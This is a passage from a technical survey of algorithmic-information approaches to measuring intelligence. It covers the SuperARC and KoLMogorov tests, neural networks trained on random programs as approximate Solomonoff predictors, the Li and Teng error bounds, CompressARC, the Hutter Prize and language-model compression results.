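The scores do not support such a broad conclusion. A model can avoid a wrong answer by copying a short string of 0s and 1s. ChatGPT-4o-mini did this every time, while the larger ChatGPT-4o was wrong every time. Yet in the KoLMogorov Test, GPT-4o wrote programs that correctly reproduced between 36% and 84% of much longer pieces of real data, mostly by copying. The two tests used different prompts, and SuperARC's was deliberately the simplest possible. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot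 reproduce the sequence, because the model may have attempted a real formula and failed, or misunderstood what counts as an answer.

The ranking also depends heavily on the weights for different kinds of answers. Claude-3.5 found a formula of the most valuable kind for 6% of the sequences, while ChatGPT-4.5 found none but scored higher by listing positions. The language models scored much better when the researchers included whole-number sequences. The paper attributes this to memorisation and leaves whole-number sequences out of the main ranking. Memory probably helps with famous sequences, but the test is also supposed to reward recognising a pattern and giving a short formula for it.

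The top entry in the published ranking, for AIXI and the researchers' own method, has a score of 1.000. The paper describes this result as "by design", so it is a reference point and not a measured victory over the language models. The paper also claims that algorithmic methods can predict a sequence "regardless of the string's complexity", which cannot be true of coin flips.

### How good the complexity estimates are

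SuperARC's reference method estimates complexity from a census of small Turing machines. It relies on Levin's coding theorem, which states that K(x) equals −log₂ of the probability that a random program prints x and halts, up to a constant. If one in 1,024 small machines prints a string, its estimate is 10 bits. Because the census covers only short strings, the block decomposition method cuts a longer string into blocks. It adds the estimates of the distinct blocks, plus log₂ of the number of times each one occurs. A string with three identical blocks estimated at 20 bits each and one other block estimated at 25 bits gets a total of 20 + log₂ 3 + 25, or about 46.6 bits.

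In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), Vitányi argues that the constant makes these estimates meaningless for short strings. The experiments he criticises concern complexities below about 20 bits, whereas the constant in the known proof of the theorem is probably much larger than 100 bits. He concludes that the method is only suggestive without a proof that avoids such a large constant. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) defends the approach but concedes that the constant for changing the reference machine can also be arbitrarily large in practice. Hector Zenil, who leads the SuperARC team, published a rebuttal of Vitányi's review in 2020.

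The census might rank strings sensibly even if its absolute values are wrong. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for this in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*. They trained small neural networks with two-valued weights to recognise handwritten digits, 200 times for each of five network sizes, and estimated the complexity of the weights during training. The block method's estimates followed the training loss more closely than did entropy, which reflects only how often each block occurs. Zenil and Felipe Abrahão worked on both this study and SuperARC. The result suggests that the method detects some structure that counting blocks misses, but it does not show that the estimates are close to Kolmogorov complexity.

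The method has a different weakness with long strings. It adds up estimates for separate blocks, so it misses a short program that connects them, such as one that generates the digits of π. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that over long distances their method has the same limits as entropy. They reply that the language models fail on short sequences, where the estimates are best, and that their conclusions do not need fine distinctions of complexity. The second point is fair, since no estimate is needed to tell whether an answer is wrong or merely copies the sequence. The estimates only adjust the score within each kind of correct answer.

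The other common estimate comes from file compressors and is only an upper bound. Vitányi considers them reasonable for natural data, assuming such data contain no hidden mathematical constructions like the digits of π. This assumption is least safe for tests built from programs, because those tests are designed to include patterns that only a program can describe. *Complexity, Entropy and the Physics of gzip* (2003) makes the same objection with a simple pseudo-random number generator, whose output has a short program that gzip cannot find.

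Compressors also add overhead, which makes up most of the compressed length of a short string. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured the complexity of an environment by the compressed length of Good and Evil's action list. In their example, a list of 26 actions compresses to 19 bytes, or 152 bits, although a plain code for the list needs only 42 bits because there are three possible actions. Rewards still tended to be lower in environments with higher measured complexity, with a correlation of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. The compressed length could therefore serve as a rough guide to difficulty, but not as an estimate of K.

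Test designers can avoid much of this trouble. An average over sampled programs, as in the AIQ, needs no complexity estimates. In the KoLMogorov Test, the length of a correct program is a true upper bound on the complexity of its output, and two such lengths can be compared without knowing the shortest one. Vitányi also reports that Bloem and colleagues showed that, for data from a restricted class of sources, there is a computable estimate whose chance of being wrong by more than k bits falls exponentially with k. A test that generates its own data from a known class could in principle use this result, although Vitányi notes that nobody had yet worked it out for concrete classes.

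### Breadth over a declared distribution

A score from sampled programs can estimate the subject's average on a stated distribution of problems, within a known margin of error. The problems are new each time, so the subject can't simply memorise the answers. To get a good AIQ score, an agent must learn many different small environments from their rewards alone.

No such test can establish universality, because every computable agent fails in an environment that rewards only the actions the agent does not choose. The obvious program for this environment contains a copy of the agent. If the agent's program has 10,000 bits, the chance of drawing that environment program at random is at most 2^(−10,000), so no test of practical size will include it.

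Whether the score predicts performance on useful tasks depends on the reference machine. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly using lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour those described by logical rules. A very simple machine favours abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. They suggest that a more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that likely environments would resemble real ones. It would be much harder to build, and its designers would have to put in their own knowledge of the world.

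The KoLMogorov Test measures the gap directly. Yoran and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million random programs and their outputs. On new synthetic sequences, 92.5% of its programs were correct, and these were on average 56% as long as the gzip-compressed data. On 128-byte pieces of real audio, text and DNA, at most 0.1% were correct. More synthetic training helped a little. On more than 99% of the audio sequences, a smaller model trained on 10,000 programs made an error within the first 16 numbers. Training it on a million programs reduced this to 88.7%.

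## Neural networks trained on program-generated data

Yoran and colleagues trained a model to write short programs for sequences that random programs had produced. A network can also learn to predict such sequences one symbol at a time, without writing any program. In theory, this training leads to a mixture predictor, and with the right training data the mixture is Solomonoff's.

### Why log-loss training produces a mixture predictor

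We can train a network on the earlier mixture of a fair coin, a source of endless 1s and an alternating source, with weights 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. We repeatedly draw one of the sources according to these weights, generate a sequence from it, and adjust the network to reduce its log loss on that sequence. We never label the sequence with its source.

Of 3,200 training sequences, about 1,600 come from the coin, and about 100 of those begin with 1010. Another 400 come from the alternating source, and all of them begin with 1010. The next bit is a 1 in all 400 alternating sequences and in about 50 of the 100 coin sequences, or about 450 of the 500 sequences that begin with 1010.

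If a fraction f of the continuations are 1s and the network assigns probability q to a 1, its average loss at this point is −f log₂ q − (1−f) log₂(1−q), which is lowest when q = f. The best output after 1010 is therefore 0.9. The mixture predictor got the same probability from Bayes' rule, but the network can arrive at it without an explicit list of sources or weights.

For any mixture ξ, the average total loss of a network ρ on sequences from ξ equals the entropy of ξ, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ξ and ρ. The divergence is zero only if ρ gives every sequence the same probability as ξ does. The network therefore predicts exactly like the mixture if it is large enough to represent the mixture and training finds the weights that minimize the loss.

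Researchers call this amortized prediction because the computationally intensive work of comparing sources happens once, during training. The weights then stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new source only through the symbols in its context.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that tested this on sources for which the exact mixture is easy to calculate. In the earliest experiment, recurrent networks trained on coins with various biases made the same predictions as the exact Bayesian method, and their internal states tracked the numbers of heads and tails. A harder experiment used coins whose bias changed without warning. On sequences of 256 flips, the networks' total loss was within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact algorithm's. A network trained with one distribution of switching times did worse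 on another, as does the exact algorithm for the first distribution, so the networks had acquired the assumptions built into their training data.

Amortization can also replace a long calculation with a short one, with some loss of accuracy. The review describes networks that learned to predict how the chess program Stockfish would evaluate 530 million positions. The largest, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles without searching through any moves, while a network with 9 million parameters solved 88.9%. Stockfish, which does search, solved 99.8% when given 50 milliseconds per move.

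### Random programs as training data

If a universal machine fed with coin flips generates the training sequences, the mixture they are drawn from is Solomonoff's M by definition. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to train networks on such data, in *Learning Universal Predictors*. Sampling from M is much easier than calculating it, because it only requires running a random program and recording its output.

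To keep the sampling finite, the researchers limit each program to L bits, s steps and n printed symbols. As these limits grow, the resulting probabilities rise towards those of M. If a program stops printing early, the researchers stop scoring the network at that point. Suppose 100 sampled programs begin with the same output, after which 60 print a 1, 30 print a 0 and 10 print nothing more. Only the 90 that continue count towards the network's score, so its best prediction for a 1 is 60/90, or 2/3. Solomonoff preferred to rescale probabilities this way, so the network is trained to approximate his version of the predictor.

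The machine, called BrainPhoque, is a variant of the minimal language BF, on which Legg and Veness based their test of agents. It has seven instructions and 17 output symbols. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. The machine chooses each new instruction only when execution reaches it, so it wastes no time generating code that would never run.

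Only about 0.02% of random programs printed anything other than a regular pattern. To get more interesting data, Grau-Moya and colleagues collected the programs with interesting output and measured how often each instruction followed the two before it. Sampling new programs with these frequencies raised the share of interesting sequences to 2.5%. They proved that such changes to the sampling keep the predictor universal, as long as every finite program has a positive probability and each individual infinite program has probability zero.

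The sampling probabilities must also keep the same total as programs get longer. If a program of ℓ bits gets the weight 4^(−ℓ), for example, the total shrinks with each additional bit. On fair coin flips, the resulting predictor infinitely often assigns a probability below 1/3 to the bit that occurs, although the correct probability is always 1/2.

The theorem allows researchers to favour programs that resemble human tasks without giving up universality in the limit, but it doesn't establish how much a finite network benefits. The networks in the preprint were trained before the improved sampling was ready, so nearly all of their machine-generated data were regular patterns.

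### The 2024 experiment

Grau-Moya and colleagues used two other kinds of data for comparison. One came from random context trees, the sources for which context tree weighting is the exact mixture predictor. The other came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, checking parity, adding binary numbers and sorting. The tasks span different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. Each network trained on all 15 tasks together, and in testing the researchers scored only its predictions of the answers, because the questions were mostly random.

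The researchers compared a transformer, the design behind current language models, with four recurrent networks. A transformer can look back at every symbol in its context, while a recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The recurrent networks were a plain one, an LSTM, which has a more elaborate memory, a plain one with an added stack, and a plain one with an added tape. The researchers trained three copies of each architecture at each of three sizes. The largest transformer had only six layers. Each copy trained for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences per step, or 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols.

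| Data | Standard of comparison | Main result on sequences of 256 symbols | Best architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context trees up to depth 24 | Context tree weighting, which is optimal | The largest transformer and LSTM match the standard | Transformer, with the LSTM very close |
| 15 algorithmic tasks | The correct answers | Larger networks are more accurate | Transformer, by a clear margin |
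| Random programs | A bound from the length of the program | All networks beat the bound, and larger ones do better | Large networks generally |

The result for context trees is the most informative because the best possible performance is known. The largest transformer had almost the same regret as context tree weighting, and their predictions on individual sequences nearly matched. The plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst, so more memory did not guarantee that a network would learn to use it well.

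Nobody can calculate M for random programs, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on M's loss. They took the program that had generated each sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and counted log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, for each remaining instruction. A program of 20 instructions gives a bound of about 56 bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that beating this bound is not trivial, because it is calculated from the hidden program and the networks receive only the output. They also call the bound loose. It includes only the program that generated the sequence, but many others may print the same sequence, and some may be shorter. The comparison therefore cannot show how close the networks came to M.

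The averages also mostly reflect simple sequences. If one program in 5,000 prints something irregular, a test set of 6,000 sequences contains about one such case. Regret increased with program length, as the theory predicts.

The researchers then took the networks trained on random programs and tested them on the other two kinds of data. On the algorithmic tasks, the transformers improved most, with a small gain in accuracy, and on the context trees, the LSTMs did. These gains were measured against a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability, which is easy to beat. They suggest that the networks had learned some patterns useful elsewhere, but they are weak evidence of a universal method.

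The networks failed most clearly on sequences longer than the 256 symbols they had trained on. All of them got worse beyond that length, and the transformers failed almost immediately, often with errors ten times those of the other networks. LSTMs performed best. Context tree weighting works equally well at any length. Genewein and colleagues think the cause is probably the way transformers encode positions, since the codes for positions above 256 never appear in training. Training determines the best prediction only for contexts that occur in the training data, and predictions in other contexts depend on the architecture. Solomonoff's theorem, by contrast, gives a guarantee about the entire future of a sequence.

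A fixed network also performs a limited amount of calculation for each symbol. Directly imitating a program that runs for 1,000 steps would take a network about 1,000 layers deep. Shallow networks can sometimes learn shortcuts, such as combining many steps of a simple machine at once, but no general shortcut is known. A trained network is also a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is a simple sequence it never learns.

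### How far the Bayesian interpretation extends

Genewein and colleagues argue that large sequence models, including those trained on human data, are best understood as amortized Bayesian predictors. On this view, a model trained on enough varied data approaches a universal predictor, although the gap is still large and will never close. They also mention a study by Shinnick and colleagues, in which transformers pretrained on procedurally generated data developed modular internal structures for algorithmic reasoning.

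One objection comes from a test that every Bayesian predictor should pass when the order of the data does not matter. If the predictor gives the next coin flip a 60% chance of heads, and would raise this to 65% after seeing heads, it must lower it to 52.5% after seeing tails, so that the average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, remains 60%. According to the review, Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violate this rule. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the training loss, which no real model reaches. They are correct, but this means the test cannot refute the interpretation unless someone also specifies how large the deviations may be.

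*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction is consistent with Solomonoff induction but is not evidence for it, because any sufficiently general predictor exploits visible regularities, whether or not it weights programs by their length. This objection is weak for context trees, where researchers can compare the network's probabilities directly with those of the exact mixture. It is much stronger for random programs and human text, where no exact mixture is available.

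The Bayesian interpretation also predicts what a context can achieve. If a network has trained on coins with every bias, a context of 70 heads and 30 tails makes it predict well for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Genewein and colleagues explain that some suitable context exists for any single source with positive weight in the training data. But suppose the target is a collection of coins, half with a bias of 0.3 and half with 0.7. As a context gets longer, the network's predictions usually settle on one bias, so no context prepares it equally well for both. Matching that target generally requires further training to change the weights. Whether short contexts could always steer Solomonoff's predictor is an open question.

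The review splits a network's expected loss on a source into the source's own randomness, the divergence between the source and the mixture M, and the divergence between M and the network. The last term is correct only on average over all sources. For a particular source, the exact term is the average of log₂(M(x)/ρ(x)) over the sequences x that the source produces, where ρ is the network. If M assigns those sequences very low probability, they hardly affect the divergence between M and the network, however badly the network predicts them.

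Grau-Moya and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper that errors in approximating the predictor add to Solomonoff's bound. This is reassuring if the errors are small on the sequence being predicted, but training controls only their average across sequences.

### When a small average gap hides a large error

Li and Teng (*Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, 2026) worked out how much this difference matters. Let ξ be a mixture in which source S has weight w(S), and let ρ be a network whose total log loss over the whole sequence is, on average, at most η bits above the minimum. They measure error by summing the squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities of both possible next bits, so their totals are twice those in the earlier statement of Solomonoff's theorem.

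Averaged over sources with the training weights, the network's extra error compared with the mixture is at most

(ln 2) · η

The proof uses the fact that any other prediction has a higher average squared error than the mixture's, by the squared distance between the two predictions. After 1010 in the three-source example, the coin has weight 0.2 and produces a 1 with probability 0.5, while the alternating source has weight 0.8 and produces a 1 with probability 1. The mixture predicts 0.9, and its average squared error is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.04. If a network predicts 0.8 instead, the average is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.05. The increase of 0.01 is the squared distance between 0.9 and 0.8. The total extra error is the sum of these squared distances over all contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs, and a version of Pinsker's inequality shows that it is at most (ln 2)η.

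For a single source S, the guarantee is much weaker. The network's total squared error is at most

1.1 · (log₂(1/w(S)) + η/w(S))

where 1.1 is a rounded constant. The first term is familiar from the exact mixture. The second appears because a source with weight w(S) contributes only that fraction of its loss to the average. With Solomonoff's weights, η/w(S) becomes η · 2^K, up to a constant factor, where K is the complexity of the source.

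If η = 0.01 and K = 20, the average extra error is at most 0.007, but the extra error on one source can be of the order of 10,000. The exact mixture would have a total error of at most about 14 on that source.

Li and Teng prove that errors of this size are possible by constructing a network that has them. They choose a deterministic source and a beginning of its sequence that has a low probability q under the mixture. The network copies the mixture's predictions except after this beginning, where it gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each for the next N bits. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of expected loss in its context, and that context occurs with probability at most q, so the average loss rises by at most Nq. But when the chosen source generates the data, this beginning always occurs, and every altered prediction adds 1/2 to the squared error.

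For q = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, N can be 10,485. The network then guesses at random for 10,485 bits, with a total squared error of about 5,240, yet its average loss is still within 0.01 bits of the minimum.

The proof that this can happen with Solomonoff's weights uses sources whose beginnings are about as improbable as the sources themselves. Each sequence consists of m 1s, a 0, m bits with no short description, and then 0s forever. The opening 1s give the length of the irregular part. Without them, a program would need extra bits to specify that length, and the proof would give a slightly weaker result. There is one such source for every m, so the bound is tight for infinitely many sources.

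An ordinary test would rarely detect such an error. In a set of 6,000 random sequences, the size Grau-Moya and colleagues used, a beginning with probability 2^(−20) has about a 0.6% chance of appearing. If the network guessed at random for the roughly 230 bits after that beginning in 256-bit sequences, its average loss would rise by only about 0.0002 bits.

The theorem establishes that such networks exist, but not that training produces them. A trained network uses the same weights in all contexts, so it may handle a rare beginning well because that beginning resembles common ones. However, there is some evidence of the problem in practice. In distillation studies cited by Li and Teng, a small network learned to imitate a larger one, and gains in average performance came with losses on rare groups of examples.

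The bound for single sources implies that if η is finite over the entire infinite sequence, the network's total error on every source is finite, so it eventually predicts well on all of them. But Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can do this for every computable sequence. Every real network therefore has an infinite gap from the full Solomonoff mixture. The results about a small η can apply to real networks only for sequences of limited length or for smaller mixtures.

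### Changing the test data or the reference machine

People seldom use a network on exactly the distribution it trained on. Li and Teng cover this case with a theorem about new weights. Suppose no source's weight in the test is more than C times its weight in training. Compared with a mixture predictor built for the test weights, the network's average extra error is then at most

(ln 2) · (√(log₂ C) + √(C · η))²

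If the test uses the training weights, C is 1 and the formula reduces to (ln 2)η. If the test uses only some of the training sources, in their original proportions, C is 1 divided by those sources' share of the training weight.

| Share of training weight on the test sources | Limit on extra error after perfect training | Limit with a gap of 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
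| 1/100 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 27.7 |
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | about 7,900 |

For common sources, imperfect training adds little to the error from not knowing which sources the test will use, but for rare ones it accounts for nearly all of the possible error. This depends on the combined share of the whole group of sources, so a network can have a useful guarantee for a large family of tasks even if each task is rare.

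This is a reason to add data from an important but rare family. If that family makes up a tenth of the training data and training still gets within 0.01 bits of the new minimum, the limit for its sources is 3.2, however rare they were before. Li and Teng use the same argument to support mixing machine-generated data with real data. The argument also applies to fine-tuning, where a network trains further on a new task. Fine-tuning on the new task alone gives no guarantee for the old ones, but if half of the fine-tuning data come from the original training distribution, the limit on extra error is 0.9 for both the new task and the old ones. If only a tenth of the data come from the new task, the limits are 3.2 for the new task and 0.2 for the old ones.

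Changing the reference machine also changes the weights. If the complexity of every source differs by at most c bits between two machines, its weight can differ by a factor of up to 2^c, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 can contribute another factor of up to 2^c. C is therefore at most 4^c. For c = 10 this is 2^20, the last row of the table. The limit on the extra error is then 13.9 for an exact Solomonoff predictor for the wrong machine, but about 7,900 for a network with a gap of only 0.01 bits.

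The usual answer to the objection about reference machines is that the choice of machine adds a penalty of only a fixed number of bits. For a learned approximation, the penalty can grow exponentially with that number. It still does not depend on the length of the sequence, but it may be too large to be useful. Choosing a machine for training a network on random programs therefore requires more care than the theory of the ideal predictor suggests.

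Training on a finite number of sequences can also make the expected loss infinite. Suppose a learner can choose only between a source that always produces 0 and a coin that lands 1 with probability 1/4, and the true source is a fair coin. With probability 2^(−m), all m training flips are 0, so the learner chooses the first source and has infinite loss when a 1 appears. The expected loss is therefore infinite for every m, even though a training set of all 0s soon becomes extremely unlikely as m grows. Squared error avoids this problem because it can't exceed 2 for any one symbol. Li and Teng prove that, for squared error, the part of the expected gap due to finite data falls exponentially with the number of training sequences.

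This decline can be extremely slow, depending on the source. In their proof, its rate is proportional to the square of the smallest probability of any possible sequence. For 20 fair coin flips that probability is 2^(−20), so the bound guarantees nothing until the network has trained on trillions of sequences. The 2024 networks matched context tree weighting after 64 million much longer sequences, so they must have relied on regularities across contexts that this proof does not use.

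Li and Teng also suggest two ways to protect rare sources during training. If the training data have category labels, one can minimise the worst excess loss in any category instead of the average, and the trained network does not need the labels. The other way is to minimise the average of a higher power of the total log loss, so that very large losses count for more. If the loss is squared, the term η/w in the bound for a single source becomes √(η/w). However, the bound also gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and η now measures the gap in squared loss, which may be harder to keep small.

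### The bias of an untrained network

A network's predictions depend on more than its training data. In the 2025 paper *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues studied which functions a network tends to compute before it has seen any data. Sterkenburg describes their experiment, in which the networks computed Boolean functions. These functions turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. With three inputs, such a function is a list of eight answers, and there are 256 possible lists. If we choose a list at random, each has the same probability. Mingard and colleagues instead chose the network's weights at random and recorded which function it computed.

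Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function roughly followed 2^(−k), where k is an estimate of its complexity from Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated pieces. The result did not depend much on how the researchers drew the random weights. They suggested that this bias might explain why large networks work well on new data, if real data are simple in the same way. They also found the bias qualitatively similar to Solomonoff induction, since both allow every hypothesis in principle and make simpler ones exponentially more probable.

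Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting and possibly significant, but he doubts that Solomonoff's theory adds anything to it. The experiment relates the networks to one compression method, but every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and so has some simplicity bias. Calling this bias an approximation to the universal one does not explain why it suits real data. In his view, identifying the bias can only be a starting point for finding out which data it suits.

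His criticism applies more to the interpretation than to the finding. Lempel–Ziv compression existed long before these experiments, and nobody designed it to fit neural networks, so the match is a real discovery about them. But like gzip, the method misses many patterns that short programs produce, so a match with it is no evidence that networks favour short programs in general. Grau-Moya and colleagues regard the bias as convenient for approximating Solomonoff induction with limited data, when the training sequences alone do not determine the predictions.

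### Solving puzzles by compression alone

A network can also be used to find a short description of a single problem, with no training on other problems. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, applied this idea to ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, such as moving every object one cell to the right. The solver is then given the first grid of a new pair and must produce the second.

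Their method, CompressARC, starts a new network with 76,000 parameters for every puzzle. The network turns an array of random numbers into probabilities for the colour of every cell, including the cells of the missing grid. The method then adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of the random numbers to minimise the sum of two quantities:

- the number of bits needed to specify the random numbers, measured by how far their distribution has moved from a standard one
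- the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions for the known grids, which is its log loss on them

If the network gives a cell's true colour a probability of 1/2, for instance, that cell adds one bit to the description length. The missing grid adds nothing, whatever colours the network puts there. The network fills in that grid as a by-product of finding a short description of the rest, and if the description has captured the rule, the filled-in grid should be the answer. This is minimum description length prediction, with gradient descent in place of a search through programs.

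With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles after 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes, on each. By 2024, a system based on a large language model had reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Liao and Gu also list a neural network trained only on ARC data at 40.3% and a brute-force search through rules at 40%. These results come from different sets of puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable. CompressARC's scores are far from competitive, but it is notable for how little data it uses.

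It is less clear that the result supports universal induction. The sum that CompressARC minimises leaves out the network's weights. Even at one bit each, the 76,000 weights would take up more space than a typical puzzle, so the program it finds is not short once the weights are counted. Much of the knowledge needed to solve the puzzles is in the network's design. Liao and Gu built the network so that swapping colours, rotating the grids or reordering the examples makes the same change to its output, and they gave it operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. They used the training puzzles to help choose these features, although the network never trains on those puzzles.

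For comparison, a standard image network, a U-Net, trained only on each puzzle's own example pairs, solved 0.75% of the puzzles. CompressARC differs from the U-Net in both its objective and its specially designed layers, so the comparison does not isolate compression's contribution to the improvement.

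## Prediction of real data: compression tests and language-model loss

Nobody knows the true probability distribution behind encyclopedia articles or sound recordings, so researchers don't know the lowest possible loss on such data and cannot compare a learner with an exact mixture predictor, as they can on data from random context trees. They can still measure the regret of one predictor against another on the same data.

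This comparison is fair only if no predictor contains a copy of the data. Compression contests prevent this mainly by counting or limiting the program's length. Developers of language models instead measure loss on data held out of training.

### Compression contests

The best-known contest is the Hutter Prize, funded by Marcus Hutter. Entrants losslessly compress enwik9, a one-billion-byte extract from Wikipedia. According to *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Hutter reasons that Wikipedia is a good snapshot of human knowledge, so a program that compresses it extremely well must in some sense understand that knowledge. Hutter intends to keep funding the prize even after his death, according to *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*.

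An entry's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it. If the program's size did not count, an entrant could put all of enwik9 inside the program and submit an empty compressed file. Counting both sizes makes the contest a search for a short two-part description, as in minimum description length prediction.

The program must use less than 10 GB of memory and finish within about 50 hours. According to *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026), it also may not use graphics processors or a network connection. A new record must be at least 1% smaller than the last one, and the winner receives €5,000 for each 1% reduction. In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the total to 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits for each byte of text. This was 1.59% less than the previous record and earned them €7,950. It was still the listed record in June 2026,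 when a new entry had to be smaller than 109,685,197 bytes.

These rules reward learning much more than stored knowledge. A decompressor larger than the current record could not win even if it predicted every byte of Wikipedia perfectly. At one byte per parameter, this excludes every pretrained network with more than about 111 million parameters. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission, includes a pretrained network whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes. Such a program has to learn nearly everything else about English while it unpacks the file.

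The Hutter Prize is a weaker test of generality. Entrants may tune their programs to enwik9, and the programs need not work on any other file. The score therefore does not show whether a new record came from a better way of learning or from closer study of this one text.

Another contest, the Large Text Compression Benchmark, uses the same file but allows more computation. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip compresses the file to about 323 MB and the leading entry to about 97 MB, both including the program. The leading entry's total is about an eighth smaller than the Hutter Prize record. The entry belongs to the cmix family, as Orav and Knoll's does, and uses an ensemble of neural networks to predict each bit.

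*The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) reports on a contest for general-purpose compressors. The organisers collected sixteen files of different kinds, published some for training and kept the rest hidden for testing. Entrants could use up to 8 GB of memory, and the decompressor could not exceed 1 MB, which ruled out large pretrained networks. The organisers ran 117 valid entries alongside established compressors.

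No entry was best by every criterion. Fast programs led on scores that reward speed. More elaborate models produced smaller files but took longer. The organisers also compared the entries by how well they compress together and found clusters of closely related programs, so the 117 entries represent fewer than 117 independent ideas. They tested selected entries on four large outside datasets, where several matched or beat established compressors. This is better evidence of generality than a record on enwik9, because the entrants could not tune their programs to the hidden files. But sixteen files are a small sample, and they do not come from any stated distribution of problems.

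### Counting a language model's weights

A large language model predicts text far better than gzip does, but its weights take up enormous space. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) measured both with three sizes of Qwen3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The test files were 1 MB of English news from 2026, a papal encyclical from May 2026, and James Joyce's novel *Finnegans Wake*. Greene chose the news and the encyclical because they appeared about a year after the models, which could therefore hardly have memorised them.

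The table gives the result in bits per byte. An uncompressed file has 8.

| Compressor | News | Encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* | News, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 | 4,801 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 | 32,001 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 | 112,001 |

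At one byte per parameter, the smallest model's weights take up 600 MB, 600 times the size of the news file. But the weights stay the same size however much text the model compresses. On news, this model uses about 1.67 fewer bits per byte than zstd, a widely used compressor. Greene estimates that beyond about 2.88 GB of similar text, the model's compressed output and weights together would take up less space than zstd's output.

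Whether to count a model's weights toward the compressed size depends on the purpose of the measurement. A complete description of a single file includes them. For a model that will process trillions of tokens of new text, the weights add a negligible number of bits per token, and loss on held-out text is the more useful figure. However, held-out loss does not separate the contribution of knowledge in the weights from that of learning in context.

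If a network learns while it compresses, the sender does not have to transmit its trained weights. In this method, called prequential coding, the sender and the receiver start with identical random weights, which a short program can generate. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the network's current predictions. The receiver decodes the batch, and both then train on it in exactly the same way, so their weights are identical when the next batch arrives. The total code length is the sum of the losses throughout training, plus the length of the training program. Hurwitz and colleagues report that NNCP, which has one of the top two entries in the Large Text Compression Benchmark, learns from the file in this way.

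The theory's regret bounds concern the total loss over training, and they apply here because the training program is itself a computable predictor. Developers usually publish only the average loss at the end of training. Suppose two networks each go through a trillion tokens once and both finish at 1 bit per token, but the first averaged 1.2 bits during training and the second 1.5. The second network's code for the training text is 37.5 GB longer, even though the final losses are equal.

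### Images and sound

If a model has learned something general about prediction, it should do well on kinds of data it was not trained on. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. They cut photographs and recorded speech into short pieces, presented the bytes to the model as text characters, and used its predictions for arithmetic coding.

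Chinchilla reduced the image pieces to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, designed for images, achieved 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, achieved 30.3%. Since the weights were fixed, the model must have picked up the statistics of each piece from its context, for example that neighbouring points in an image tend to have similar brightness. But at two bytes per parameter the weights are 140 GB, and each test set was 1 GB. Counting the weights, Chinchilla expanded the data to about 14,000% of its original size.

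The same study included much smaller transformers trained only on Wikipedia, which compressed text well but made the images and speech larger. In the 2024 study *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained transformers with millions of parameters on 165 GB of text, images, audio or combinations of these, then tested them on 1 GB of each kind from other datasets. Even with its weights counted in the compressed size, the best model reduced the audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. A single small model could learn several kinds of data, but usually did poorly on a kind missing from its training.

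These studies suggest that transfer between kinds of data depends on scale, at least for transformers of that period. They also show why transfer would rarely help in a compression contest, since a model large enough to transfer is far larger than the test files. Both studies are old for this field, and Hurwitz and colleagues report that neural networks have since become the best lossless compressors for text, images and driving video. However, separate records for each kind of data are not evidence that one model transfers between them.

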